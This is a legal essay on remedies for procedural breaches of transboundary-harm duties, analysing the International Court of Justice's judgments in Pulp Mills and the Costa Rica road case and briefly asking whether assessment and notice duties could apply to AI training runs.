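# Remedies for Procedural Breaches Without Proven Harm, and Whether Procedural Duties Can Restrain AI Development

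## Duties, breaches and remedies in the law on cross-border harm

International law leaves states largely free to build, license and run what they like on their own territory, provided they take care not to do serious harm to other states. Before a state allows an activity that may cause such harm, it must therefore study the risks, warn the states that might suffer and discuss precautions with them. Lawyers call duties to take steps like these before or during an activity procedural obligations. Substantive obligations concern the activity itself, such as a duty to take adequate measures against significant harm or to keep a factory's discharges within a set limit.

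A state can skip required procedural steps and still harm nobody. The International Court of Justice faced two cases roughly like this. *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010) concerned pulp mills that Uruguay authorised on a river it shares with Argentina, and the road case (2015) concerned a road that Costa Rica built along its border with Nicaragua. In each, the Court found a procedural breach but no proven harm, and it granted only declaratory relief, which is a court's statement that a state broke the law, with no order to do or pay anything. The vote on the procedural breach in *Pulp Mills* was thirteen to one against Uruguay, according to the press release on the case. Uruguay did have to go on monitoring the mill and cooperating with Argentina, but its river treaty already required both, so it owed nothing new after the ruling. Anyone who hopes to restrain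 the development of artificial intelligence (AI) through duties of assessment and notice needs to take that result into account.

### The duty to prevent harm

The duty to prevent harm underlies the procedural steps. It belongs to customary law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law, so it applies even where no treaty does. UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), a note from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, traces the duty's early history. The *Trail Smelter* arbitration concerned fumes that drifted from a Canadian smelter into the US state of Washington. The tribunal held in 1941 that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, to cause significant injury in another state. In the later *Corfu Channel* case, British ships had struck mines in Albanian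 waters, and the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and warned nobody.

The most detailed account of the duty is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). The Commission is a United Nations body of legal experts that codifies international law and proposes ways to develop it. Its Prevention Articles are not a treaty. Pemmaraju (2023), who was the Commission's rapporteur when it finished the articles, recalls in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the UN General Assembly took note of them.

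The Prevention Articles apply to activities under a state's jurisdiction or control that international law does not prohibit and that carry a risk of significant harm to another state through their physical consequences. "Significant" harm must be more than detectable, but it need not be serious or substantial. Risk combines the probability of an accident with the size of the harm, so a small chance of disaster and a large chance of significant harm both qualify, but a very small chance of merely significant harm does not. The requirement of physical consequences excludes harm from a state's monetary policy, for example. The International Law Commission gives the example of stockpiled weapons, where the articles cover the risk that the depot will explode but not the risk that an army will one day fire the weapons.

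Under Article 3, the state where the activity takes place must take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm, or at least to minimise the risk. The standard is due diligence, which requires adequate care but not a guaranteed result. A state has therefore not necessarily broken the rule when a well-regulated plant explodes, but it probably has if it never regulated the plant properly. In 1986, for example, Switzerland acknowledged that it had failed to regulate its pharmaceutical industry adequately before the Sandoz accident polluted the Rhine.

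The care required of a state depends on the danger. Very hazardous activities call for stricter rules and more vigorous enforcement. The standard also changes over time, so governments have to keep up with new technology, and it is higher for a rich and well-organised state than for a poor one. But a state cannot excuse a failure to act by arguing that its own laws gave it no power to do so. In the nineteenth-century *Alabama* arbitration, the United States complained that Britain, a neutral in the American Civil War, had failed to stop warships from leaving its ports for the Confederacy. Britain defined due diligence as the care governments ordinarily take in domestic matters. The tribunal leaned towards the broader American definition and objected that Britain had overlooked its duty to amend laws that were too weak.

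UNIDIR draws two conditions from *Corfu Channel*, that the state knew of the potential harm and that it had a real possibility of preventing or reducing it by reasonable action. The presence of the danger on the state's soil does not alone prove that it knew. But ignorance is a limited excuse under the Prevention Articles, because the duty includes trying to find out which activities are dangerous.

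Lawyers still disagree about whether due diligence is a legal principle, an obligation in its own right, or only a yardstick for other obligations. The Commission took it up as a separate topic in 2025 and received a first report in 2026. Subedi (2025) writes in *Interlinkages between human rights, climate action and due diligence obligations of states* that the Court's advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025 appears to have turned a relatively soft principle into a powerful standard.

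### Assess, notify, consult

Suppose a company wants to build a chemical plant on a river, a few kilometres before the river enters another country. Under the Prevention Articles, the upstream government must require a permit for the plant, and three procedural duties govern how it decides whether to grant one.

The state must assess the risk (Article 7). In practice this usually means an environmental impact assessment, a study of a project's likely effects done before the government authorises it. Here the study might estimate what a burst tank would do to the drinking water of the towns downstream. The articles require the study to evaluate the possible harm across the border, but they don't otherwise prescribe its contents, and they let each state choose who writes it. Usually the operator does, under government guidelines, though the International Law Commission presumes that the state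 will name an authority to check the work and will accept responsibility for that authority's conclusions.

If the impact assessment shows a risk of significant harm, the government must notify the downstream state (Article 8) and send it the study of the burst tank and the technical data behind it. The government may not decide on the permit until that state replies or six months have passed. This is a modest form of standstill, a duty not to authorise or begin a project while the required procedure is under way.

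It must also consult if either side asks (Article 9). The downstream government might want a second containment wall, or an alarm that rings in its own waterworks. The two sides must seek a solution in good faith. In the *Lake Lanoux* arbitration, over the sharing of an international watercourse, the tribunal held that consultations must be genuine and not "mere formalities".

The downstream state gets no veto, though. If the talks fail, the upstream state may go ahead, so long as it takes its neighbour's interests into account. The International Law Commission included this rule because the activities are lawful and often economically important, and because a neighbour acting in bad faith could otherwise block them by refusing to agree. The three duties therefore secure information, some time and a fair hearing, but not a particular outcome.

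### Breach without damage

A second set of rules, the International Law Commission's 2001 Articles on State Responsibility, sets out when a state has broken the law and what it owes as a result. The Commission published them with a commentary (International Law Commission, 2007). They are not a treaty either, but courts rely on them heavily. The United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, Second Edition* (2023) counts 453 instances, up to January 2022, in which courts, tribunals and other bodies referred to the articles, their earlier drafts or the commentary.

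Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Conduct includes omissions as well as actions, so Albania's silence about the mines counted. In the river example, the ministry's failure to study the risk or warn the neighbour would be an act of the state, but a leak from a private chemical works would not by itself be one.

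Damage is not on the list. Whether a breach requires it depends on the particular obligation, and the International Law Commission found no general rule that it does. If states agree by treaty to enact a uniform law and one of them never enacts it, that state is in breach, and the others need not show that they lost anything. Other obligations work differently. A state answers for failing to prevent genocide only if genocide in fact occurs, as the Court held in 2007. Pellet (2011), in *Some Remarks on the Recent Case Law*, concludes from the Court's judgments that it looks for attribution and breach, and at that stage pays no attention to damage. (Pellet had been one of Argentina's counsel in *Pulp Mills*.)

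Damage is left out because in many fields the harm from a single breach is distant or uncertain, as when one boat fishes in the closed season or one factory slightly exceeds its emission limit. States may still want firm commitments in such fields to protect their long-term interests, and a rule that excused every breach without visible harm would make those commitments meaningless.

The opposite view once had support inside the Commission. Pemmaraju recounts that Robert Quentin-Baxter, the first rapporteur on liability for lawful but dangerous activities, proposed in the early 1980s that failure to take a required step should "not in itself give rise to any right of action". His successor, Julio Barbosa, dropped that sentence after criticism but still held that an affected state could seek redress only if the failure resulted in harm. The 2001 commentary takes a middle position. A state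 that neglects its duty of prevention may incur responsibility, but its neglect does not make the activity unlawful. On that view, the chemical works may lawfully operate even though the government broke the law in permitting it.

### What a state owes after a breach

The Articles on State Responsibility attach six consequences to a wrongful act:

- Continued performance (Article 29): the state must still perform the obligation it broke.
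- Cessation (Article 30(a)): it must end the wrongful act if the act is still continuing.
- Assurances and guarantees of non-repetition (Article 30(b)): it must promise not to repeat the breach, or take steps to avoid doing so, if circumstances so require.
- Restitution (Article 35): it must restore the situation that existed before the wrongful act, unless this is materially impossible or the burden is out of all proportion to the benefit of having restitution instead of compensation.
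- Compensation (Article 36): it must pay for any financially assessable damage that restitution does not make good, including proven loss of profits.
- Satisfaction (Article 37): for injury that neither of those can repair, it must acknowledge the breach, express regret, apologise or do something else of the kind.

Article 31 requires full reparation for the injury a breach has caused. The forms of reparation are restitution, compensation and satisfaction. "Injury" covers both material damage, meaning loss that the claimant can show and value, and the legal injury a state suffers when another disregards its rights. The *Rainbow Warrior* arbitration of 1990 concerned legal injury. France had agreed with New Zealand to keep two of its agents on a Pacific island for three years, but let them leave early. New Zealand lost no money, but the tribunal found an affront to the country's dignity and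 prestige. It issued declarations as satisfaction, declined to order compensation, and recommended that France put two million dollars into a fund for friendly relations between the two peoples.

A court's declaration can itself be satisfaction. In *Corfu Channel*, the British Navy swept Albanian waters for mines after the explosions, and the Court declared that this had violated Albania's sovereignty and that the declaration was "in itself appropriate satisfaction". The International Law Commission points out that Albania had asked for nothing else, so the case does not settle whether a declaration is enough when the injured state says it is not. In *Pulp Mills*, Argentina asked for much more and received the same remedy.

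A state with a procedural complaint would most like restitution, since it could mean tearing the plant down. The commentary to Article 34 limits this remedy. When the broken duty is a procedural condition on a state's power to act, restitution should not give the injured state more than it would have had if the other state had performed the duty. If the upstream government had followed every step, its neighbour would have had a study, up to six months to answer it, and talks in good faith, but no right to a river without a chemical works. Demolition would therefore overcompensate it. This reasoning is generally sound, but it is least convincing where the missing talks might well have changed the project, by moving the site or adding the second wall, and by then nobody can say what they would have produced.

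### Who can bring a case

All of this requires a court that can hear the case. The International Court of Justice is the principal judicial organ of the United Nations, and its judgments bind the parties and cannot be appealed. It can hear disputes only between states that have consented. A state can consent in advance by making a general declaration that accepts the Court's jurisdiction over legal disputes, or by joining a treaty with a clause that sends disputes about that treaty to the Court. In *Pulp Mills*, jurisdiction came from the river treaty, so the Court declined to hear Argentina's complaints about noise and bad smells, which the treaty did not cover.

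The state that complains of a breach is usually the one it injured. But some obligations, called *erga omnes*, are owed to all states, and any state may invoke a breach of them. The Court's examples include the bans on aggression, genocide and slavery.

### Why AI training comes into it

A training run is the computation, lasting weeks or months, that produces an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Some lawyers would extend the duties to assess, notify and consult to large training runs. They argue that each run takes place under some state's jurisdiction, that the state could regulate it beforehand, and that a dangerous model might do disastrous harm abroad, even if the chance is small. Others could dispute whether harm that travels through software is a "physical consequence" of the computation.

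States already disagree about whether due diligence is a legal duty in cyberspace. In 2015 a United Nations group of government experts agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts by computer. The group's 2021 report called on states to take reasonable steps once they are aware of such acts or have received notice of them in good faith, but did not require them to monitor everything that happens on their networks. UNIDIR lists the legal status of due diligence, the knowledge it requires and the threshold of harm among the questions still open.

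## What the Court decided in Pulp Mills and in the road case

### The mills on the River Uruguay

A 1975 treaty between Argentina and Uruguay governs the use of the River Uruguay, which forms part of their border. The treaty created a joint river commission, known by its Spanish initials as CARU. A state that plans works liable to affect the river must inform the commission, which has 30 days to decide whether the plan might cause significant damage to the other state. If the commission thinks it might, or cannot agree, the planning state must send its neighbour, through the commission, the technical data needed to judge the effects. The neighbour has 180 days to reply. If it objects, it must give technical reasons and suggest changes, and the two governments then have another 180 days to negotiate. After that, either may go to the International Court of Justice.

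Two foreign companies wanted to build pulp mills on the Uruguayan bank near the town of Fray Bentos. The first, the Spanish company ENCE, gave Uruguay's environmental authority an impact assessment in July 2002. The commission asked Uruguay for a copy that October and again the following April, but got a summary written for the public. Uruguay authorised the mill on 9 October 2003 and sent Argentina the assessment eighteen days later. ENCE gave up the site in 2006.

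The Finnish company Botnia did build the other mill, Orion, which Payne (2010), in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*, calls one of the largest pulp mills in the world. Uruguay authorised it on 14 February 2005, although the commission had asked for more information three months earlier and had received no document about the mill from the government. Uruguay then issued permits for clearing the ground in April, a port in July, and the chimney and concrete foundations in August. Argentina received the file only between August 2005 and January 2006. Over the same months, experts from both countries met twelve times to look for a settlement, and by 3 February 2006 both governments had declared the talks a failure. Argentina sued that May. The mill started up on 9 November 2007 and had been running for almost two and a half years when the Court gave judgment on 20 April 2010.

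On these facts the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had broken the treaty's procedure from beginning to end:

- It did not inform the commission before it authorised the two mills and the port.
- It did not notify Argentina of the plans through the commission, and it sent the impact assessments only after it had authorised the mills.
- It authorised construction while the period for negotiation was still running, and so failed in its duty to negotiate.

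The Court rejected several defences from Uruguay. Uruguay pointed out that the companies had told the commission about their plans themselves, but the Court held that the duty lay on the state and that information from a company or any other private source could not replace official information. Uruguay also relied on a March 2004 understanding between the two foreign ministers, under which it would pass on information about the ENCE mill. The Court accepted that two states may agree to replace the treaty procedure for a particular project, but Uruguay had never sent the promised information, and the understanding did not cover Orion. The Court also found that Argentina had not waived its rights by joining the expert talks.

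The Court sided with Uruguay on one important point. It rejected Argentina's argument that Uruguay could not build until the Court had ruled on the project, and held that once the talks had failed a state could go ahead "at its own risk". Uruguay's wrongful conduct therefore stopped on 3 February 2006, more than four years before judgment and long before the mill made any pulp.

### The evidence on pollution

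Argentina also had to show that the mill had harmed the river, or at least that Uruguay had taken too little care to prevent harm. Argentina argued that the treaty's precautionary approach put the burden on Uruguay to prove the mill safe. The Court replied that this approach might help in interpreting the treaty but did not reverse the burden of proof.

The two governments had filed a huge number of measurements, but Argentina failed to prove its case on one substance after another. The river carried too much phosphorus, which feeds algae, but Argentina did not dispute Uruguay's figures showing that the mill added about 15 tonnes in 2008 to a yearly total of about 19,000. Argentina blamed the mill for an algal bloom on 4 February 2009. Uruguay blamed sewage from carnival crowds in the Argentine town of Gualeguaychú, and the Court found the link to the mill unproven. Argentina's figures for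 a fall in dissolved oxygen appear to have been measurements of the water's demand for oxygen. Its evidence on dioxins included a single contaminated fish, from a species that migrates widely and so could have picked them up elsewhere.

On 9 January 2008 the mill's waste water contained 13 milligrams per litre of a group of chlorinated and similar compounds, above the limit of 6. The Court did not find a breach because it had no convincing evidence that this was more than an isolated episode. It concluded that there was "no conclusive evidence" that Uruguay had failed to act with due diligence or that the discharges had damaged the river's water, wildlife or ecological balance.

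That finding is about proof and does not establish that the mill was harmless. But in deciding remedies, the Court treated the lack of proof as meaning that Uruguay had broken no substantive obligation.

### Argentina's four requests

Argentina asked the Court to order Uruguay to end its wrongful acts, restore the earlier situation by dismantling the Orion mill, pay for any remaining damage, and guarantee that it would respect the consultation procedure in future. Uruguay argued that if the Court found procedural breaches, a declaration would be adequate satisfaction.

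The Court dealt with the request for cessation in two sentences. It held that its finding of wrongful conduct was itself a measure of satisfaction for Argentina, and that there was nothing left to stop because the procedural breaches were in the past. This follows from the Court's view that the breaches ended on 3 February 2006. Argentina had argued that building and operating the mill was one continuing violation of the procedure, in which case there would still have been a breach to stop.

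Dismantling was the request that counted. Argentina argued that restitution takes precedence over the other forms of reparation, and that the bad effects of a skipped procedure outlast the breach. The Court's answer, in paragraph 275 of the judgment and the paragraph before it, comes down to this:

1. Reparation must be appropriate to the injury, taking into account the nature of the wrongful act that caused it.
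2. Argentina had no veto. When the negotiation period ended, Uruguay was free to build and run the mill without Argentina's consent.
3. On the evidence, the operation of the mill broke no substantive obligation.
4. Dismantling the mill is therefore not an appropriate remedy for the procedural breaches.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which leads to the same comparison with full performance as in the International Law Commission's commentary. If Uruguay had fully performed its obligations, Argentina would have had the studies in time, 180 days to object and 180 days of talks, and then Uruguay could have built the mill.

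The argument also needs the third premise, because Uruguay could have been free to build the mill but not to run it. If Argentina had proved serious pollution, that premise would have failed, and the Court could have considered ordering Uruguay to dismantle the mill or at least fit better equipment. Uruguay had conceded in its pleadings that the Court could order extra protective measures if the mill fell short of the treaty's substantive requirements. So when a state builds after failed talks, the risk it takes seems to be that someone later proves a substantive breach, and a procedural breach adds little to that risk.

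The weak point is that the Court mentions in the same paragraph that construction began before the negotiations were over, but draws no conclusion from it. Argentina was negotiating about a mill whose foundations and chimney Uruguay had already approved. Proper talks probably would not have moved the mill, since Botnia had compared four sites in 2003 and rejected the other three for reasons such as low water and nearby housing. But they might have changed its equipment, which is the kind of question the 180 days of negotiation are meant to settle. Argentina complained that the mill lacked a third round of waste-water treatment, which would have removed more of the phosphorus. Uruguay agreed that this was feasible but objected that it would use more energy and chemicals and produce more sludge.

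The Court also recalled the rule on disproportionate burdens but did not apply it, although it could have. Uruguay had argued that demolition would be disproportionate because of the jobs and revenue it would destroy, and that a court should measure the burden on the day of its ruling. Argentina replied that the burden should be measured no later than the day it sued, since Uruguay had built the mill knowing that Argentina wanted it gone. Uruguay's own statement at the interim stage in 2006 supported Argentina, because Uruguay had said that it would itself bear the risk of having to dismantle the mills if it lost. The Court never decided which date was right. It based its reasoning on which remedy fit the injury, regardless of cost, so the same reasoning would have protected a cheap mill as well as an expensive one.

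Still, the Court did not hold that restitution is never available for a procedural breach. Uruguay had made a similar argument, that the treaty's articles on liability for pollution allowed only compensation. The Court answered that those articles concerned pollution and did not rule out other forms of reparation for breaches of procedure.

Argentina claimed compensation for losses in tourism and agriculture. The Court rejected the claim "for the same reasons", because Uruguay had broken no substantive obligation. It did not separately ask whether skipping the procedure might itself have caused some loss.

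Argentina's remaining request, for guarantees, closely matched the breach, because Argentina wanted a promise about the procedure that Uruguay had ignored. Such a promise would have placed little burden on Uruguay. The Court refused on the ground that it must presume a state's good faith. As a general rule, it assumes that a state will not repeat conduct that a court has declared wrongful, so it orders guarantees only in special circumstances, and it found none here.

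No judge voted for a remedy stronger than a declaration. Only Santiago Torres Bernárdez voted against the finding of a procedural breach and the statement that a declaration was appropriate satisfaction. Uruguay had chosen him as a judge ad hoc, which a state may do when no judge of its nationality is on the bench. The Court cleared Uruguay of substantive breaches by eleven votes to three, with Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma and Argentina's judge ad hoc, Raúl Vinuesa, dissenting. But all the judges, including those three, voted to reject Argentina's remaining requests.

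### Route 1856

In October 2010 Nicaragua began dredging the San Juan River, which runs along part of its border with Costa Rica. It also dug a channel through a small wetland at the river's mouth that both states claimed, and sent soldiers there. Costa Rica sued in November. In December it began to build a road near the river, and a year later Nicaragua sued over the road. The Court joined the two cases in 2013 and decided them in one judgment on 16 December 2015. Lawyers usually cite that judgment as *Costa Rica v. Nicaragua*, but in the road case Nicaragua was the claimant and Costa Rica was the state in breach.

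The road case concerns Route 1856 Juan Rafael Mora Porras, which Costa Rica planned to run for nearly 160 kilometres within its own territory, 108 of them along the San Juan River. The river belongs to Nicaragua up to the Costa Rican bank, so soil that washes off the road into the water crosses the border immediately. Costa Rica did no impact assessment before starting construction.

In *Construction of a Road in Costa Rica along the San Juan River* (2015), the International Court of Justice relied on general international law because no treaty procedure like the one for the River Uruguay applied. That law requires an impact assessment only where there is a risk of significant harm, so a state must first check for such a risk. Costa Rica said it had made a preliminary check and found no such risk, since the road was modest, built partly on existing tracks, and beside a river already full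 of sediment. A preliminary check would have been a proper first step, but Costa Rica produced no evidence of one, so the Court assessed the risk itself, as it stood at the end of 2010.

The Court considered the project's size, location and surroundings. About half of the riverside stretch was new construction, and about half lay within 100 metres of the bank. Nearly 18 kilometres lay within 50 metres, and in places the road came within 5 metres of the water. Workers would have to cut into slopes and clear forest, in a region that gets hurricanes and earthquakes. The route crossed one internationally protected wetland and ran close to another, on the Nicaraguan side. The Court held that all this created a risk of significant harm, mainly from sediment, and that Costa Rica should have assessed it.

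Costa Rica mainly argued that an emergency excused it from assessing the road's impact. It said that with Nicaraguan soldiers in the disputed wetland, it needed the road at once to reach police posts and to evacuate remote villages if fighting broke out. Its own law exempted emergency works from impact assessment. The Court held that domestic law may determine what an assessment contains but not whether a state must carry one out. It did not decide whether international law has an emergency exception, because it was not persuaded that there was an emergency. The road would take years to build and served only part of the area, and work had already begun when Costa Rica issued its emergency decree in February 2011.

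Costa Rica also pointed to its later studies, including an Environmental Diagnostic Assessment from November 2013. These studies described the damage done by stretches of road already built and how to reduce it. The Court said they came too late, because an impact assessment has to assess future effects and shape the design.

Nicaragua also complained that Costa Rica had neither notified nor consulted it. The Court declined to examine this complaint, saying that under general international law the duty to notify and consult arises if an impact assessment confirms a risk of significant harm, and Costa Rica had not done an assessment. The reasoning is coherent, but its effect is odd. A state that does an assessment, finds such a risk and keeps quiet breaches the duty to notify and consult, while a state that never does the assessment breaches only the duty to do one.

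### Two per cent of the river's sediment

Both sides agreed that soil from the road reached the river but disagreed about how much. Nicaragua's main expert estimated 190,000 to 250,000 tonnes a year. Costa Rica's estimated about 75,000, which Costa Rica itself thought too high. Costa Rica's expert estimated that the San Juan carries roughly 12.7 million tonnes of sediment a year in total, and one of Nicaragua's experts estimated 13.7 million. The Court saw no need to choose between the experts, because even on Nicaragua's numbers the road contributed at most 2 per cent of the river's sediment load, which varies a great deal.

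Nicaragua argued that the road caused significant harm whatever the percentage. It said that the river already held more sediment than it could bear, so any addition did harm, and that harm is significant as soon as it can be measured. The Court rejected both arguments. It found that Nicaragua had not shown that the river had a critical level or that the road had pushed it over one, and it held that an effect is not significant just because it is measurable.

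The Court also rejected Nicaragua's more specific claims. Nicaragua said that it had to dredge more, but it offered no evidence of this. It pointed to "huge" deltas of soil along the Costa Rican bank, but satellite images showed that at least two of them were older than the road. It alleged harm to fish but did not precisely identify the species. One study found poorer water quality and fewer small bottom-dwelling animals below the road, but it examined small streams on the Costa Rican side, and the Court would not extend the result to a river almost 300 metres wide.

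The only measurements of sediment in the San Juan came from a Nicaraguan government institute, for 2011 and 2012, and they showed no significant effect from the road. Costa Rica reasonably asked why Nicaragua had not sampled its own river. Nicaragua answered that sampling would not help, because nobody knew how much sediment the river had carried before the road. This answer had some merit, since a proper impact assessment in 2010 could have recorded that baseline and Costa Rica had not done one. But Nicaragua could have compared the water above and below the building works without a baseline, and it never did. Costa Rica's breach therefore explains only part of why the evidence of harm was thin.

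### Nicaragua's requests

The Court found unanimously that Costa Rica had violated its duty to carry out an impact assessment. Nicaragua had asked for much more than a declaration of the breach, but the Court held that the declaration was the appropriate satisfaction.

Nicaragua wanted Costa Rica to cease its continuing wrongful acts. In *Pulp Mills* the Court could identify when the breach had ended, but that was harder in the road case because Costa Rica was still building. The Court instead said it had no grounds to order cessation because the missing assessment was not then affecting Nicaragua's rights and was not likely to affect them further.

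Nicaragua also wanted the area restored as far as possible and compensation for the rest, including its added dredging costs. The Court held that neither restitution nor compensation was appropriate without significant harm. It also saw no need to appoint a neutral expert to evaluate the damage, because Nicaragua had not shown any.

When the Court refuses restitution in paragraph 226, it cites paragraph 271 of *Pulp Mills*. That paragraph only records Uruguay's argument, and the Court's own reasoning is in paragraphs 273 to 276. The citation may be just a slip, but it could mislead, because Uruguay's argument was broader than the Court's reasoning. Uruguay had argued that restitution is not the right remedy where a state is responsible only for procedural breaches. The Court in *Pulp Mills* relied on a particular treaty, under which the time for negotiation had run out and Uruguay had become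 free to build. Costa Rica and Nicaragua had held no such talks about the road, so no period had run out. The same result probably follows under general law, which also gives a neighbour no veto, but the Court did not explain this.

Finally, Nicaragua asked the Court to order Costa Rica not to undertake further development in the area without an impact assessment. Costa Rica accepted that it had to carry one out for any further works that carried a risk of significant harm, and the Court confirmed this in its reasoning. But it dismissed the request, adding that it had no reason to suppose Costa Rica would ignore the judgment. Nicaragua therefore got a clear statement of Costa Rica's duty for future works, but no order whose breach it could have brought back to the Court as a violation of the judgment.

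The Court rejected the remaining submissions in both cases by thirteen votes to three, with Judges Bhandari and Robinson and Judge ad hoc Dugard against. Their separate opinions suggest reasons for dissenting other than wanting Costa Rica to do more for Nicaragua. Robinson thought that the Court should have decided Costa Rica's claim that Nicaragua had unlawfully used force, which the majority found it unnecessary to consider. Dugard, whom Costa Rica had chosen, thought that Nicaragua should have carried out an impact assessment for its dredging, but the majority had found that the dredging posed no risk of significant harm to Costa Rica and so required none. Bhandari wrote mainly about the content of impact assessments and wanted international law to set minimum standards for it. Gilbert Guillaume, whom Nicaragua had chosen, voted with the majority.

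### What Nicaragua had to pay

In the other half of the same judgment, the Court did order compensation. It held that the disputed wetland belonged to Costa Rica and that Nicaragua had violated Costa Rica's sovereignty by digging three channels and stationing soldiers there. Nicaragua dug two of the channels in 2013, in breach of a binding order from the Court to keep its personnel out.

Costa Rica received the same remedy for its non-material injury that Argentina had received in 2010. The Court declared that Nicaragua had violated Costa Rica's territory and disobeyed the Court's order, and it held that this declaration was adequate satisfaction. It again refused guarantees of non-repetition, noting that Nicaragua had complied with a later order to withdraw, and it refused to make Nicaragua pay Costa Rica's legal costs. The Court therefore does not reserve bare declarations for breaches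 of procedural duties, since it also gave one for the presence of Nicaraguan soldiers on Costa Rican territory.

The difference was the material damage. Nicaragua had cut down trees and cleared vegetation on Costa Rican land, and Costa Rica had spent money repairing the harm, so the Court held unanimously that Nicaragua must compensate it. The two governments failed to agree on a sum within the twelve months the Court gave them, and on 2 February 2018 the Court set the amount at US$378,890.59. Costa Rica had asked for about $6.7 million. The award was the Court's first for environmental damage. It consisted of $120,000 for the lost trees and other natural goods and services, $2,708.39 for restoring the wetland, $236,032.16 for Costa Rica's expenses from the unlawful works, and interest on those expenses.

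## Whether skipping an assessment is itself a failure to prevent harm

The Court refused Argentina and Nicaragua stronger remedies largely because neither had proved that the project it challenged broke a substantive obligation or did significant harm. Both refusals rest on the assumption that a state which skips a procedural step has broken only a procedural rule. But the duty to prevent harm is a duty to take care, and a state that never assesses a project's risks has arguably not taken care. If so, it has also broken the substantive duty, and the Court needed a better reason for granting only a declaration. Maljean-Dubois and Richard, in *The International Court of Justice's Judgement of 20 April 2010*, call the distinction between procedure and substance "artificial" and blame it for leaving Argentina with satisfaction as its only remedy.

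Suppose a state builds a road beside a border river without any impact assessment, and no harm follows. Now suppose a state licenses a chemical works after a careless assessment that ignored the towns downstream, and a tank later bursts and poisons their water.

### Separate duties with a functional link

In *Pulp Mills*, Argentina argued that a breach of the river treaty's procedural rules automatically breached its substantive rules. The treaty's stated aim was the "optimum and rational utilization" of the river, and Argentina held that the two states could achieve this only through the agreed procedure. Uruguay accepted that the procedure was a means to this end, but thought the Court should examine procedural and substantive breaches separately and determine the consequences of each.

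In paragraphs 77 to 79 of the judgment, the International Court of Justice sided with Uruguay. It noted that the treaty worded its substantive obligations broadly and its procedural ones narrowly, so that the procedure would help the two states carry out the treaty. But it found nothing in the treaty that made a procedural breach automatically a substantive one. A state could not meet its substantive obligations just by following the procedure, or excuse skipping the procedure by showing that the river was clean. The Court added that the connection between the two would break if a state skipped the procedure and then abandoned the project. It concluded that there was a "functional link" between the two kinds of obligation, but that states could still have to answer for each separately.

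Separating procedural duties from the duty to prevent harm helps the complaining state. Uruguay could not defend itself by saying that the river was fine, because its duty to inform Argentina did not depend on the river's condition. It might have had that defence if the procedure had only been a means of preventing harm.

In *Pulp Mills* (2010), the International Court of Justice left open what counts as a substantive breach (para. 79), and asked both whether Uruguay had taken due care and whether the mill had damaged the river. The Court went further in its 2015 judgment in the road case, where it dismissed Nicaragua's substantive claim because Nicaragua had not proved significant harm (para. 217). On that reasoning, a careless state that happens to do no harm breaches no substantive duty.

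The Court has also changed how it classifies impact assessments. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), it examined the mill's assessment under Article 41 of the treaty, which contains the substantive duty to prevent pollution. It wrote in paragraph 204 that a state does not exercise due diligence if it fails to assess works that may affect the river. In 2015, it treated assessment as a procedural obligation. Under its 2010 approach, Costa Rica's missing assessment would have looked like a substantive breach. This doesn't prove that the Court was wrong in 2015, since Article 41 belongs to one treaty, but the line between procedural and substantive duties is evidently less firm than paragraph 79 suggests.

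### One duty of care from planning to monitoring

Judge Joan Donoghue agreed that Costa Rica had broken the law by not assessing the road, but she rejected the distinction. *Separate Opinion of Judge Donoghue* (Donoghue, 2015) begins with the sovereignty of both states. Costa Rica is free to build roads on its own territory, but it may not ignore their effects on Nicaragua, because Nicaragua is its equal. Nicaragua has no veto over the roads. The law reconciles these positions by requiring due diligence, and Donoghue held that this single duty covers every phase of a project, including planning, assessment, the decision to go ahead, construction and monitoring.

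A state that is careless at the planning stage has therefore broken the duty, even if no damage follows. Donoghue thought this explained how the Court could find Costa Rica in breach when Nicaragua had shown no harm. If carelessness at a later stage causes harm, the state has broken the same duty and also owes reparation for the damage. So she saw no use in separating procedural from substantive obligations.

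Her approach makes it less certain that a missing assessment is a breach. She doubted that state practice supports a specific customary rule requiring impact assessments. Nicaragua and Costa Rica had each invoked such rules against the other, so neither had reason to cite contrary practice, and the Court was badly placed to survey national laws by itself. She did think that a state would be "hard pressed" to explain why it went ahead with a risky project without assessing it, though this leaves the state some room to try.

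In another respect, her approach is more demanding than the Court's. The Court had required notice only once an assessment confirmed a risk. Donoghue pointed out that only Nicaragua could take samples from the San Juan River or allow Costa Rica to take them. Costa Rica could hardly have assessed the road's effect on the river without asking Nicaragua first, so due care may require notice before the assessment as well as after it.

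Jutta Brunnée, a law professor in Toronto, would keep both the general duty of care and the specific rule. Her *Procedure and Substance in International Environmental Law* describes procedural duties as part of the duty to prevent harm and also independent of it. A state that skips an assessment breaks a specific rule and, depending on the circumstances, also fails in due diligence. She suspects that the Court in 2015 split prevention into a duty to take careful steps against harm, which it treated as procedural, and a duty to take care not to cause harm, which it treated as substantive. She agrees that carelessness alone doesn't breach the substantive duty. But the split means that this duty has no effect until harm occurs, which is odd for a duty of prevention.

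### Dugard's warning about hindsight

Judge ad hoc John Dugard disagreed with Donoghue about the source of the duty to assess. In *Separate Opinion of Judge ad hoc Dugard*, he called it a customary duty in its own right, noting that the Prevention Articles, the Rio Declaration of 1992 and the Convention on Biological Diversity all set it out without mentioning due diligence. In his view, due diligence governs how carefully a state must assess, so a state that assesses carelessly also breaks the duty.

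His main reason was practical. If the duty to assess comes from a general duty of care, a state can argue in court years later that no care was ever needed because no harm occurred. An independent duty depends on the risk as it stood when the state planned the project. The neighbour has to show only that risk, which is easier than proving significant harm.

Dugard thought that the Court relied on hindsight when it held that Nicaragua's dredging of the San Juan needed no impact assessment. He reviewed the evidence of risk to Costa Rica's wetland. Nicaragua's planning documents had considered only Nicaragua's environment. In 2011 an advisory mission under the Ramsar Convention, a wetlands treaty, reported that dredging would alter the wetlands of both countries and that studies should come first. Nicaragua dismissed this report as an unfinished draft. It had disclosed the report only when Costa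 Rica asked for it, and one of Nicaragua's own experts had not seen it when he was questioned about it in court.

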